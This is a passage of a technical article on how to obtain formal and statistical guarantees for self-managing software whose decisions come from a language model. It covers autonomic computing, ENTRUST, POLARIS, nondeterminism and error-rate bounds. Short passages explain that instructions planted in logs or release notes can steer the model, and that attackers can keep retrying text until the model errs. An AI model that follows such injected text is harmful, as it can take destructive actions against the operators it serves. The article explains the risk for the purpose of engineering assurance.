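# Formal guarantees for self-managing software whose decisions are made by a language model

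## Self-managing software and the place of the language model in it

Self-managing software monitors a running computer system and changes it without waiting for a person. It may add servers when traffic rises, restart a process that has stopped responding, or return a service to its previous version after a faulty release. Researchers also use the term "self-adaptive system" and distinguish two parts. The managed system does the work users care about, such as running a web shop and its database. The manager observes the managed system, decides on changes and carries them out.

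For most of the field's history, engineers built the manager's decision component as a set of rules, a search procedure or a controller from control theory, all of which they could model and analyse mathematically. Since about 2023, some managers have instead used a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text piece by piece by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same alert can lead to different actions on different days. Engineers want a guarantee from any manager, meaning a claim that a requirement holds, always or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. It is much less obvious how to establish such a claim when an LLM makes the decisions.

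### Autonomic computing and the MAPE-K loop

The idea can be dated fairly precisely to March 2001, when Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed "autonomic computing" in a speech at Harvard. IBM's manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, followed that October and argued mostly about labour. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, hundreds of thousands of computing jobs in the United States were unfilled, and some estimates of the workers needed to support a fully connected world exceeded 200 million. IBM took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious attention. Administrators would set goals and the system would work out the details. IBM hoped they could state those goals in "plainspeak", but suitable technology for this took about twenty years to arrive.

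In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), IBM researchers Kephart and Chess turned the manifesto into an engineering programme. A self-managing system would configure, optimise, heal and protect itself. Each manager would run a loop of four functions (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) that share a store of knowledge. Engineers now call this the MAPE-K loop.

To see what each function does, suppose a web service may run between 4 and 20 identical server copies. About once a minute, its manager receives a latency alert, which means responses are taking too long. The manager may add copies, restart a component, undo the latest release, or delete the whole environment and rebuild it from its description. At 14:03, it receives an alert that responses are taking 900 milliseconds against a target of 500.

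- Monitor: the manager collects processor load, error counts, the number of running copies (six) and the release log.
- Analyse: load is ordinary, but a release went out at 13:50, so the release is the likelier cause.
- Plan: undo the release, and add two copies to help the service through the change.
- Execute: send the commands to the servers.
- Knowledge: the limits of 4 and 20, the release history and the results of earlier actions, which all four functions can consult.

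At 14:04 the loop starts again. A new copy may need a minute to start, so the next alert may reflect the service before the previous decision took effect. A manager that ignored its own recent actions would keep adding copies until it reached 20. Mistakes also differ in severity. Surplus copies cost money and a needless restart drops some requests, but deleting an environment can permanently destroy data.

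Lecture slides from IBM (2004) show an early demonstration of a system for handling sudden surges of web traffic. It uses a forecaster for analysis, a performance model for planning and a controller to change the number of active servers. Engineers could inspect each part separately. Kephart and Chess expected trust to grow in stages, with automated functions first collecting information, then advising, and only later acting. They also warned that self-management would reduce human error but magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in specifying its goals.

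### Where an LLM can sit

An LLM can help with every function of the loop. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists uses ranging from reading logs to translating plain-language descriptions into formal models. For guarantees, the important difference between these uses is how directly the LLM's output affects the managed system.

The risk is lowest when the LLM only gives advice. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an LLM agent that investigates alarms for the coding assistant Kiro. In one case, it posted a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step less than 14 minutes after an alarm fired, and the engineer on duty then decided what to do. The agent has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls (requests to run a program or command with specified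 arguments) only read data. Microsoft uses a similar arrangement for its cloud databases, where the system described in *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues) diagnoses incidents through read-only queries.

Human approval becomes harder to sustain as decisions multiply. One alert a minute produces 1,440 recommendations a day, and nobody reads that many with care. Commercial products therefore offer the option of letting the agent act without approval. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes a Review mode, in which the agent proposes and a person approves, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and then reports. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can run any command in the company's cloud command-line tool, and may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. This flexibility is the selling point, but it also makes the agent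 hard to verify, because no fixed table links symptoms to actions.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) sorts such systems into levels of autonomy. Each level specifies which tools may read, which may write, and which checks the agent cannot bypass. The survey found comparatively strong evidence for reading and diagnosis, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run the whole loop. Lack of skill is probably not the main problem, since *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% success on a benchmark of reproduced incidents.

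In a different arrangement, the LLM analyses and plans inside the loop, while conventional code monitors and executes. Donakanti, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Self-Adaptation in the Age of Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4 on SWIM, a simulator of a web application. Every 200 seconds the model received the state of the system (for instance, two of three servers running at 89% utilisation) and a numbered menu of actions. A typical reply was "1 0.6", which meant taking action 1 and setting the dimmer, the probability that a page includes optional content, to 0.6. Response times stayed below 0.1 seconds, whereas they spiked above 6 seconds under the simulator's rule-based manager, but the LLM's overall score was only about 71% of the rule-based manager's. The design included a formal verifier between decision and execution, but the experiment ran without it.

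An end-to-end agent replaces the whole loop. The LLM chooses what to look at, how long to investigate and when to act, all through tool calls. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024), which reuses the title of the 2003 paper, tested whether LLMs can achieve that vision by running a hierarchy of such agents on a small demonstration shop. It placed the result at level 3 of a five-level autonomy scale. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) objects to any design in which the planner can also execute, arguing that nobody can establish a governance property for such a design. It proposes a deterministic validation step between deciding and acting, which the classic MAPE-K diagram also lacks.

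Finally, the LLM can write a controller before operation, which then runs as an ordinary program. The LLM's randomness then ends before the first alert arrives, which leaves time to check the controller slowly and thoroughly. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) takes this approach with reusable controllers, and other researchers have LLMs write plain lists of rules. However, the controller can respond only in ways that the LLM wrote down.

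### The Karlsruhe comparison

Experiments can partly answer whether to keep the loop or let an agent replace it. *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Kara, Mate and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs on two established test systems for which experts had already written rules. DeltaIoT is a wireless sensor network whose manager sets transmission power and distributes traffic over the links, trying to keep both packet loss and energy use low. In Malware Infection, the manager cuts and restores network links to contain an infection, but every cut reduces connectivity.

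The embedded version used one prompt to ask whether to adapt and another to ask for a list of actions. The agent version gave the LLM five tools for reading the status, computing metrics, looking up history, executing a change and skipping a turn. Kara and colleagues used three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and repeated each configuration ten times. One model could not call tools, so it ran only in the embedded version. In both versions, a validation layer written in ordinary code dropped any action that would break a limit of the managed system.

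Neither design was better on every measure. On DeltaIoT, the agent running the Qwen model lost 6.5% of packets, against 11.4% under the expert rules, but used about 12% more energy. The lower packet loss is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because the expert rules lost more packets than any other strategy, including doing nothing. The Malware Infection result is stronger evidence, since both agents kept about 90% of nodes healthy, against 81% for the expert rules, though network density fell from 0.89 to 0.80 with the Qwen agent.

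| Approach | Median time per decision, all models | Invalid proposals, DeltaIoT | Invalid proposals, Malware Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | about 2 ms | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | about 2 ms | 39.5% | 70.5% |
| LLM inside the loop (Qwen) | 1–9 s | 5.6% | 43.5% |
| LLM as agent (Qwen) | 11–45 s | 10.6% | 90.0% |

A median decision time of 45 seconds is uncomfortably long for a manager that receives an alert every minute, since half of all decisions take longer. The invalid proposals matter more here. On Malware Infection, validation rejected a larger share of the Qwen agent's proposals than of the random strategy's, nearly always because the agent proposed cutting a link that a node needed to keep its minimum of two. On DeltaIoT, 60% of the proposals from Gemma, another model, were invalid, and all of them would have raised the power above its maximum. Kara and colleagues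 suspect that in the agent version the growing record of tool calls competes with the stated limits for the model's attention, whereas the embedded prompt restates the task at every step.

Larger models would very likely break fewer limits, so these percentages should not be applied to current commercial agents. The validation layer does carry over, because it enforced the same limits whether 6% or 90% of a model's proposed actions were invalid. It could not stop actions that were valid but unwise, and for these Kara and colleagues suggest simulating the result before executing them. They recommend LLM managers as a provisional or fallback solution where no expert rules exist, and advise against replacing rules that work.

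### POLARIS, a design with several safeguards

Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *POLARIS*, keep an LLM at the centre of the decision but surround it with other components. They also tested on SWIM, this time with one to three servers. In their example, response time reaches 900 milliseconds, above a critical limit of 750. A Fast Controller, which follows fixed rules and uses no LLM, lowers the dimmer to 70%. Once the crisis has passed, the LLM, called the Reasoner, looks up the incident in a knowledge base and considers adding a server so that pages can carry their full content again. It tests this on a World Model, a statistical model that predicts the system's next state. If the prediction is good, the Reasoner proposes the change, and a Verifier accepts or rejects it against hard limits such as "at most three servers". The Verifier also checks the Fast Controller's actions.

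With GPT-5 as the Reasoner, POLARIS reached a total utility of 5,445 on a recorded traffic trace, slightly more than the 5,378 and 5,306 that the two best earlier managers had scored in a separate study. But it answered 6.2% of requests late, compared with 3.3% and 0.6% for those two. Pandey and colleagues' ablations, which removed one component at a time, are more informative. In a variant that gave the LLM its background data automatically, removing the Fast Controller raised late responses from 5.7% to 12.0%. A full reasoning cycle took about 7.6 seconds, which is a good reason to have a faster component for emergencies.

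A second LLM, the Meta-Learner, complicates any guarantee because it reviews past decisions and edits the Reasoner's prompt and thresholds. It may, for example, lower the server utilisation that counts as dangerous from 0.90 to 0.80. Performance improved a great deal with the Meta-Learner, but a success rate measured before an edit may not apply to the Reasoner after it. The three-server limit still holds after such edits, provided the Meta-Learner cannot change that limit. Pandey and colleagues mention stronger forms of Verifier, including formal model checkers, but their experiments used only a simple check of fixed limits. They leave open what new forms of assurance "probabilistic, language-based reasoning" will need.

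### Requirements and probabilities

Any such assurance starts from a formal requirement, one precise enough for a program to check. The simplest kind is a safety property, which states that something bad never happens. An example is "The service never runs fewer than 4 or more than 20 copies." A manager that violates it does so at a definite moment, such as when the 21st copy starts, and the log up to that moment proves the violation. By contrast, no finite log can refute "Latency eventually returns to normal," because latency might still recover after the log ends. Engineers usually add a deadline to such a requirement, such as ten minutes, and a log can then prove that the manager missed it.

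Temporal requirements concern the order of events. A common pattern is "never B before A", as in "never delete the environment before a backup has finished". A program can check this with a single bit of memory that records whether a backup has finished. Linear temporal logic, the usual notation for such rules, expresses the requirement as ¬B W A, which means that B does not occur at any step until A occurs, and never occurs if A never does. One backup in January satisfies this rule for every later deletion, so the operators probably mean something closer to "never delete without a backup from the last hour".

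Other requirements concern probabilities, and checking them requires a model of how the managed system behaves. Suppose the manager adds a copy of the service whenever it is slow. A minute later the service is normal with probability 0.7, still slow with probability 0.2, and down with probability 0.1. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state are fixed and depend only on the current state. Let p be the probability that a slow service goes down before it recovers. The service can go down in the next minute, or it can stay slow and again have probability p of going down before it recovers, so p = 0.1 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.125.

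If the manager can also undo the release, the model becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action has its own probabilities for the next state. After an undo, the service is normal with probability 0.6, still slow with 0.36 and down with 0.04. If the manager always undoes the release (assuming it can repeat the attempt), the probability p that the service goes down satisfies p = 0.04 + 0.36p, so p = 0.0625. Every other way of choosing between the two actions, including an LLM whose choice varies from minute to minute, gives a value between 0.0625 and 0.125.

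Probabilistic model checking automates this calculation. A program sets up such an equation for every state of the model, solves the equations together and compares the result with the requirement. If the requirement is "the probability of an outage before recovery is at most 0.15", any mixture of the two actions meets it. If the bound is 0.1, always undoing the release meets it but always adding copies does not, so the bound is not guaranteed when an LLM is free to choose between them.

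### Three kinds of guarantee

Some guarantees hold for every possible LLM output. A few lines of code in front of the servers can reject any request that would take the number of copies below 4 or above 20. The proof treats the LLM as a source of arbitrary text, so the guarantee still holds with a new model, a badly written prompt or even an attacker who controls the output. The proof does assume that every request passes through this code, that the count of running copies is correct, and that no other script starts servers. The guarantee also covers very little, since a manager that undid every release within a minute, good or bad, would satisfy both the limit on copies and the rule about backups.

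Whether undoing a release was the right decision is a matter of judgement, and engineers can usually guarantee only that such decisions are right in a stated share of cases. They test the LLM on alerts for which they know the right response, and claim, for example, with 95% confidence that it decides wrongly on at most 1 in 1,000 alerts. At one alert a minute, that rate still allows up to about ten wrong decisions a week. The guarantee applies only to the tested version of the LLM and to alerts like those in the test, so it may not cover a new kind of failure in the service.

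The figure of 0.125 is exact for the model of the environment, but it is guaranteed only relative to that model. If the real probability of an outage after adding a copy is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the chance of staying slow is unchanged, the same equation gives 0.25, and nothing in the original calculation would reveal the error. The guarantees in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* are also relative to a model, since the check shows that a controller meets its requirements on the model of the particular case.

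A claim that combines these kinds depends on the assumptions of each. For example, the upper limit of 0.125 in the MDP holds however the LLM chooses between adding a copy and undoing the release, but it depends on the six probabilities being right and on code that keeps the LLM from choosing a third action, such as deleting the environment.

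## Why assurance methods for deterministic controllers strain

Engineers can assure a conventional manager thoroughly because they can analyse both the manager and the system it manages. In the earlier example, the outage probability of 0.0625 came from a model of the web service and the rule "always undo the release", which is simple enough to put into an equation. If an LLM chooses the action, the model of the service is as good as before, but there is no rule to combine it with.

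### ENTRUST step by step

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) presents ENTRUST, a complete method built on this kind of calculation. Its seven stages, five before operation and two during it, produce a working manager and an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use.

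Engineers first model the manager and the managed system. The manager's model consists of four timed automata, one each for monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and permitted transitions, with clocks that can force or forbid a transition. The managed system's model is a Markov chain with some parameters left blank, because nobody knows before operation how often, say, a particular sensor will deliver data.

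In the second stage, a program called UPPAAL explores the states that the automata can reach and checks nine general properties. For example, the manager must never deadlock, and every violation of a requirement must eventually lead to a plan. UPPAAL also checks the application's own fail-safe rule. Checking a property typically took several minutes and always took less than 12.

Engineers then enter these results into a template for the assurance case, leaving gaps for evidence that they can collect only once the system is running. To build the manager, they load the automata into an interpreter that runs them directly. This avoids translating a verified model into program code, which could introduce errors, although the evidence for the interpreter itself comes only from tests. In the fifth stage, they deploy the manager.

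During operation, sensor readings supply the missing parameter values in the Markov chain. When a reading changes enough, the probabilistic model checker PRISM recalculates which available configurations meet the requirements, and the manager switches to the best of them. The software then adds the results to the unfinished parts of the assurance case and stores each version, so an auditor can later find out why a configuration was running on a given day.

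Researchers call this repeated calculation runtime quantitative verification, and it predates ENTRUST. Calinescu and Kwiatkowska (2009), in *Using Quantitative Analysis to Implement Autonomic IT Systems*, built it into a framework for IT systems "whose components can be modelled as Markov chains". A sensor easily meets that condition, but an LLM does not, at least not in a way that engineers currently know how to use.

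### An underwater vehicle loses a sensor

In one of the two ENTRUST case studies, the managed system is an unmanned underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the water, such as salinity. The manager can switch each sensor on or off and set the vehicle's speed. For every 10 metres travelled, the vehicle should take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements, and its sensors should use at most 120 joules. Among the configurations that satisfy both requirements, the manager must choose the one that minimises a weighted sum of energy use and travel time. If it finds none within 2 seconds of a change, it must stop the vehicle.

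Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, and sensor 3 drops from four measurements per second to one. PRISM evaluates all 147 configurations (seven combinations of active sensors at 21 possible speeds), and the manager discards those that break a requirement. The best-scoring configuration left uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. At that speed, the vehicle covers 10 metres in 3.125 seconds, and the two sensors take about 28 measurements (five and four per second). Under the model, 21 of them are accurate. The manager then switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off and raises the speed, in that order. If it had kept the old configuration, the vehicle would have collected only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres.

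Checking the full set took less than 1.5 seconds, within the 2-second limit. However, the time grows exponentially with the number of sensors, and Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. They ran the vehicle in a simulator and assumed that its own software and the requirements were correct.

In this example, the stopping rule holds on every path through the automata, whatever the sensors do. The figure of 21 is weaker evidence because it is an expected value. If measurements arrive as irregularly as the Markov chain assumes, more than a third of 10-metre stretches will have fewer than 20 accurate measurements, so the formal requirement is noticeably weaker than its English wording.

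### What the evidence assumes about the decision component

All of this evidence relies on properties of the decision component that engineers seldom write down because they are obviously true of a timed automaton. The most basic is that engineers can model how the component decides. UPPAAL can establish that every violation leads to a plan because the automata have few enough states for it to check them all. An LLM's weights, the numbers it learned in training, describe it completely, but there are billions of them, and no single weight corresponds to a condition such as "latency is above 500 milliseconds".

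Exhaustive checking is infeasible because an LLM has too many possible inputs. An LLM reads and generates text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of only 20 tokens. An alert with its log excerpts is much longer than 20 tokens.

Safety standards have the same difficulty. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, observe that traditional standards such as EN 50126-1 and IEC 62443 largely presuppose deterministic behaviour, static code review and predefined test coverage. Reviewing the code that runs an LLM does not show which action the model will choose, because that code mostly multiplies matrices and is the same whether the model rolls back a release or deletes an environment.

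Ordinary testing also depends on similar inputs leading to similar decisions. Conventional managers have exceptions, since a rule that fires at 500 milliseconds treats 499 and 501 differently, but engineers know where the threshold is and can test both sides of it. An LLM's decision may also change when an alert gives the latency as "0.9 s" instead of "900 ms", or when the menu lists the same actions in another order, and nobody has a list of such boundaries. Hydari and Iqbal point out that retrieved documents, stored memory and the list of available tools all become part of the model's input, so requests that look identical to an operator may reach the model as different inputs. This probably helps explain why, in Kara and colleagues' Malware Infection test, the same Qwen model made invalid proposals about twice as often when it ran as an agent as when it ran inside the loop.

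These methods also assume that the component in operation is the one that engineers verified. The ENTRUST interpreter runs the same automata until somebody replaces them. But when an operator rents an LLM over the internet, the provider can change its weights or the software that serves it. If the provider does not announce the change, the operator can discover it only through the manager's behaviour. Operators can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version of the model, where the provider offers one, or by running a model with public weights on their own machines. Even then, a component like the Meta-Learner in POLARIS may rewrite the prompt.

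Finally, conventional assurance assumes that data cannot act as instructions. The underwater vehicle's manager receives the rate of sensor 3 as a number. A false number can mislead the analysis but cannot add a new state to the planner. An LLM receives the operator's instructions, the alert, the log lines and the results of earlier tool calls as one sequence of tokens. If a developer writes "If latency rises, delete the environment and rebuild it" in a release note for a colleague on a test system, the LLM may follow it. Training models to resist this makes it rarer but does not separate data from instructions the way a fixed numeric field does. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by writing instructions to the logs.

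### Where the variation comes from

The assumption that has received the most attention is that the same input always produces the same output. An LLM violates it most visibly through sampling. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. A program called the decoder draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

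In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a model gives four actions of a customer-support agent scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If the same scores belonged to undoing the release, adding copies, restarting a component and deleting the environment, and each action were a single token, the probabilities at temperature T = 1 would be 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With one alert a minute, the manager would delete the environment about 28 times a day. Lowering T to 0.5 would reduce this to about once a day. A competent model would surely give deletion a much lower score, but the probability never reaches zero unless the decoder discards unlikely tokens before sampling.

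The random draws that choose each token come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Two copies of a model with the same weights, input, arithmetic and seed therefore choose the same first token. They then have the same text and generator state, so they choose the same second token, and so on to the end. Setting the temperature to zero also removes the randomness, because it makes the decoder always take the token with the highest score.

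In practice, neither setting is enough, because computers round after each addition, which means the order of the additions can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in LLMs. Near 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to about 1.008. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 as well.

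The order of additions varies because LLM servers process many users' requests together in batches. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the hardware splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. The token scores for an alert can therefore depend slightly on how many other requests arrived at the same moment. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one ranks first, and every later token is then based on different text.

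In September 2025, Horace He identified changing batch sizes as the main reason a language model can answer the same prompt differently at temperature zero, in a post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Until then, most engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, had believed this too, but was convinced by the new argument that a typical LLM computation has almost no step whose result depends on which processor finishes first, whereas server load, and with it batch size, varies all the time. In the post's main experiment, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different completions, which according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) first diverged at the 103rd token. When the experiment used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever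 the batch size, all 1,000 completions were the same.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that accuracy changed as well as wording. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations, or roughly three problems. The length of its responses varied by about 9,000 tokens. Models that reason at length were affected most, apparently because they often reach points where two tokens are nearly tied. In one case, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% on one configuration, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, which made "have" the more likely token. Computing with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation.

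Making a model's output repeatable slows the server, though less than it once did. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at about 61.5% for the first version of Thinking Machines' routines, and at about 34% after the developers of SGLang, an open-source LLM server, integrated them. *LLM-42* instead checks tokens after generating them and backtracks where necessary, so that only traffic that needs determinism is slowed. *Detent* (2026) aims for nearly the speed of an ordinary server. These methods help operators who run their own hardware, as long as they keep the processor type and software version unchanged. Customers of hosted models have less control. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic", and finds no hosted service that guarantees determinism.

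### Repeatability and verifiability

If an operator runs a fixed model on its own servers with a fixed seed and a fixed order of floating-point additions, the same prompt always leads to the same action. Engineers can then replay an incident exactly, provided they recorded the tool results, and can find out whether a change in behaviour came from a new prompt or from something else.

Even if an LLM manager always gives the same response to the same alert, engineers still know very little about how it will respond to a new one. Each new alert will differ from every alert they have tested, if only in its timestamp, so repeatability doesn't help. To infer the response to a new alert from earlier responses, they need a description of the manager that is compact enough to calculate with. The underwater vehicle's manager has such a description: it discards the configurations that break a requirement,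 then picks the remaining one with the lowest cost. Anyone can use this rule to work out what the manager will do at an untested sensor rate. An LLM's only complete description is the network itself, and the only general way to learn its response to a new text is to run it.

Cryptographic hash functions are an extreme example of the gap between repeatability and predictability. They are short, public programs that always return the same output for the same input, but they are designed so that nobody can predict the output for a new input without computing it. LLMs are much more regular, so testing them on a sample of alerts is informative. But engineers observe this regularity in tests and cannot derive it.

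Fixing an LLM's random seed during testing can hide a fault. If the LLM responds to an alert by deleting the environment 2% of the time, a few hundred trials with different seeds will almost certainly reveal this. With one fixed seed, every trial probably gives the same harmless answer, but a slightly different alert can still lead to a deletion later.

A manager that acts at random, however, can still be proved to meet a bound. Suppose that whenever the web service is slow, the manager tosses a fair coin to decide whether to add a copy or undo the release. Averaging the probabilities given earlier for the two actions, the service goes down in the next minute with probability 0.07 and stays slow with probability 0.28. The probability p of an outage before recovery therefore satisfies p = 0.07 + 0.28p, so p is about 0.097. This manager provably meets the bound of 0.1 on the model of the service,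 even though its next action is unpredictable. The deterministic rule "always add a copy" fails the same bound, with an outage probability of 0.125.

Computer scientists have proved much more ambitious results of this kind. Freivalds' algorithm, from the 1970s, checks whether the product of two large matrices A and B is C without multiplying them. It picks a vector r of random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work. If the claimed product is wrong, the matrix AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. Whatever the other bits of r are, at most one value of the bit that multiplies this entry can make that row of (AB − C)r zero. So the algorithm misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent repetitions bring this below one in a million. The bound holds for every possible A, B and C, including those nobody has tested.

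Both proofs work because the random choice enters at a known point, with known probabilities that do not depend on the input. An LLM's probabilities change with every prompt, and nobody can state in general how. This problem remains even when the decoder does not choose at random, but it disappears if the LLM writes a decision rule for another program to follow, because engineers can analyse the rule. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* discusses a method that proves an LLM-written policy reaches its goal on every training task, and returns counterexamples to the LLM when the proof fails.

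### What older systems already had

One could object that this comparison idealises the systems that came before LLMs. ENTRUST itself depends on estimated probabilities. Before LLMs were used to control self-adaptive systems, Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) listed the sources of uncertainty in such systems in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*. These include noisy sensors, simplified models, models that no longer match the system, and third-party components that change without notice to the owner. They also include automatic learning, which the paper says can lead to "applications with uncertain behavior". The paper concludes that no assurance case is ever finished, and that people and software must keep producing new evidence for as long as the system runs.

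The objection is right about the manager's surroundings, since an LLM makes a web service no harder to model. For the manager itself, the kind of uncertainty matters. In ENTRUST, the uncertain quantities are numbers within a structure that engineers wrote, such as the rate of sensor 3. If a number may be wrong, engineers can repeat the calculation with other values and see how much the result changes. The other case study, a currency trading system, shows how well this can work. It uses six third-party services with two possible providers each, which gives 64 combinations. When a provider's reliability changes, the manager measures the new value, checks all 64 combinations again and selects one by a fixed, verified procedure. After one such change, the selected combination had a success probability of 0.926, above the required 0.9.

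Some older managers also learned their decision procedure, which left engineers with no readable rule to check. But such a manager typically took a few measurements as input and chose from a fixed list of actions. With four measurements and ten values for each, engineers could run it on all 10,000 combinations and check the results. These tests would cover the range fairly densely, though they would not prove anything about the values in between. Engineers cannot build a comparable grid of test inputs for a manager that takes free text.

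| Difficulty | In older managers | With an LLM | New or larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque decisions | Some learned policies, with few inputs and a fixed list of actions | Free text as input, possibly any command as output | Larger |
| Random choices | Usually with known probabilities | Probabilities that change with each prompt | Larger |
| Abrupt changes of decision | Mostly at thresholds that engineers could locate | Also after changes in wording or order | Larger |
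| Changes without notice | In third-party services | In the decision component as well | Larger |
| Other customers' traffic | Could slow the manager down | Can also change what it decides | New, but avoidable on one's own hardware |
| Data acting as instructions | A programming error that engineers could repair | A consequence of how the model takes in text | New |

The problem in the last row is "new" because current LLMs have no equivalent of the fix for its well-known precedent. For decades, attackers have typed database commands into web forms, and carelessly written programs have executed them. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the data to the database separately, and a reviewer can confirm that they did. Current LLMs receive both instructions and data as tokens and have to infer which is which.

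Differences of degree, such as slower decisions, can also make a method impractical. The field handled change by re-verifying continually, which is practical for the underwater vehicle because a complete check takes less than 1.5 seconds. When a provider replaces an LLM, the operator has to repeat the tests. At 45 seconds per decision, the slowest median in Kara and colleagues' comparison, 3,000 test alerts would take about a day and a half if run one after another. During that time, the web service would receive more than 2,000 real alerts.

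## Estimating how often the model decides wrongly

Engineers estimate an LLM's error rate from a sample, much as a factory inspector estimates the share of faulty parts. Three thousand test alerts are just enough to support a claim like the earlier one, that with 95% confidence the LLM decides wrongly on at most 1 alert in 1,000, provided it makes no mistakes in the test. The statistics are old and simple, and the main difficulty is getting enough trials that resemble real operation.

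### Upper bounds from test results

Engineers can test the LLM on N alerts drawn at random from those the web service produces, comparing each action with the right one. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the LLM makes no mistakes with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 1,000 and p = 0.3%, this is about 5%. A higher error rate would make a faultless run even less likely, so after 1,000 trials without a mistake, engineers can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.3%. In general, setting (1 − p)ᴺ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is very close to 3/N.

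If the LLM makes k mistakes in N trials, the upper bound is the error rate p at which the probability of k or fewer mistakes is exactly 5%. That probability is the sum of C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ from i = 0 to i = k. This is called the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tools that agents depend on, such as a program that removes personal data from text. The paper writes the bound as a quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, which most statistical software can compute. In 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.30% with no mistakes, 0.47% with one and about 1.0% with five.

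A manager that receives one alert a minute makes 525,600 decisions a year, so an error rate of 0.3% permits about 1,600 wrong decisions. The same limit applies to any one kind of mistake. If the LLM never deleted the environment in 1,000 trials, those trials alone cannot rule out about 1,600 needless deletions a year.

| Error rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Trials needed, no mistakes | Trials needed, one mistake | Wrong decisions still permitted | Time to receive enough real alerts, no mistakes |
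|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 5,300 a year | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 530 a year | 2 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 1 in 2 years | 6 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1 in 1,900 years | 5,700 years |

The main obstacle to running the larger tests is finding enough different, realistic alerts and knowing the right response to each. An expert who spends five minutes on each alert needs 250 hours for even 3,000 of them, and a test of three billion would need a million times as many. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. At 45 seconds per decision, about 4,300 copies of the model could get through three billion alerts in a year.

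The 95% means that if engineers ran many such tests, at most 5% of them would give a bound below the true error rate. This no longer holds if the engineers keep changing the prompt until one version passes. If they try 20 prompts that all have an error rate of 0.3%, each on 1,000 new alerts, there is a 64% chance that at least one makes no mistakes. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt first and then testing it once on alerts they have not used before.

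Running 100 alerts ten times each is also no substitute for running 1,000 different alerts. Suppose the LLM always mishandles one kind of alert, which makes up 1% of the total. A sample of 100 alerts has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. All 1,000 runs can then be correct even though the true error rate is more than three times the supposed bound. Repeated runs instead measure how much the LLM's answer to the same alert varies.

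The bound also doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose inputs at random. Solko-Breslin and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers cannot influence when a tool fails. An LLM that reads logs hardly satisfies that assumption, since anyone who can write to the logs can keep trying different text until some of it causes a mistake.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

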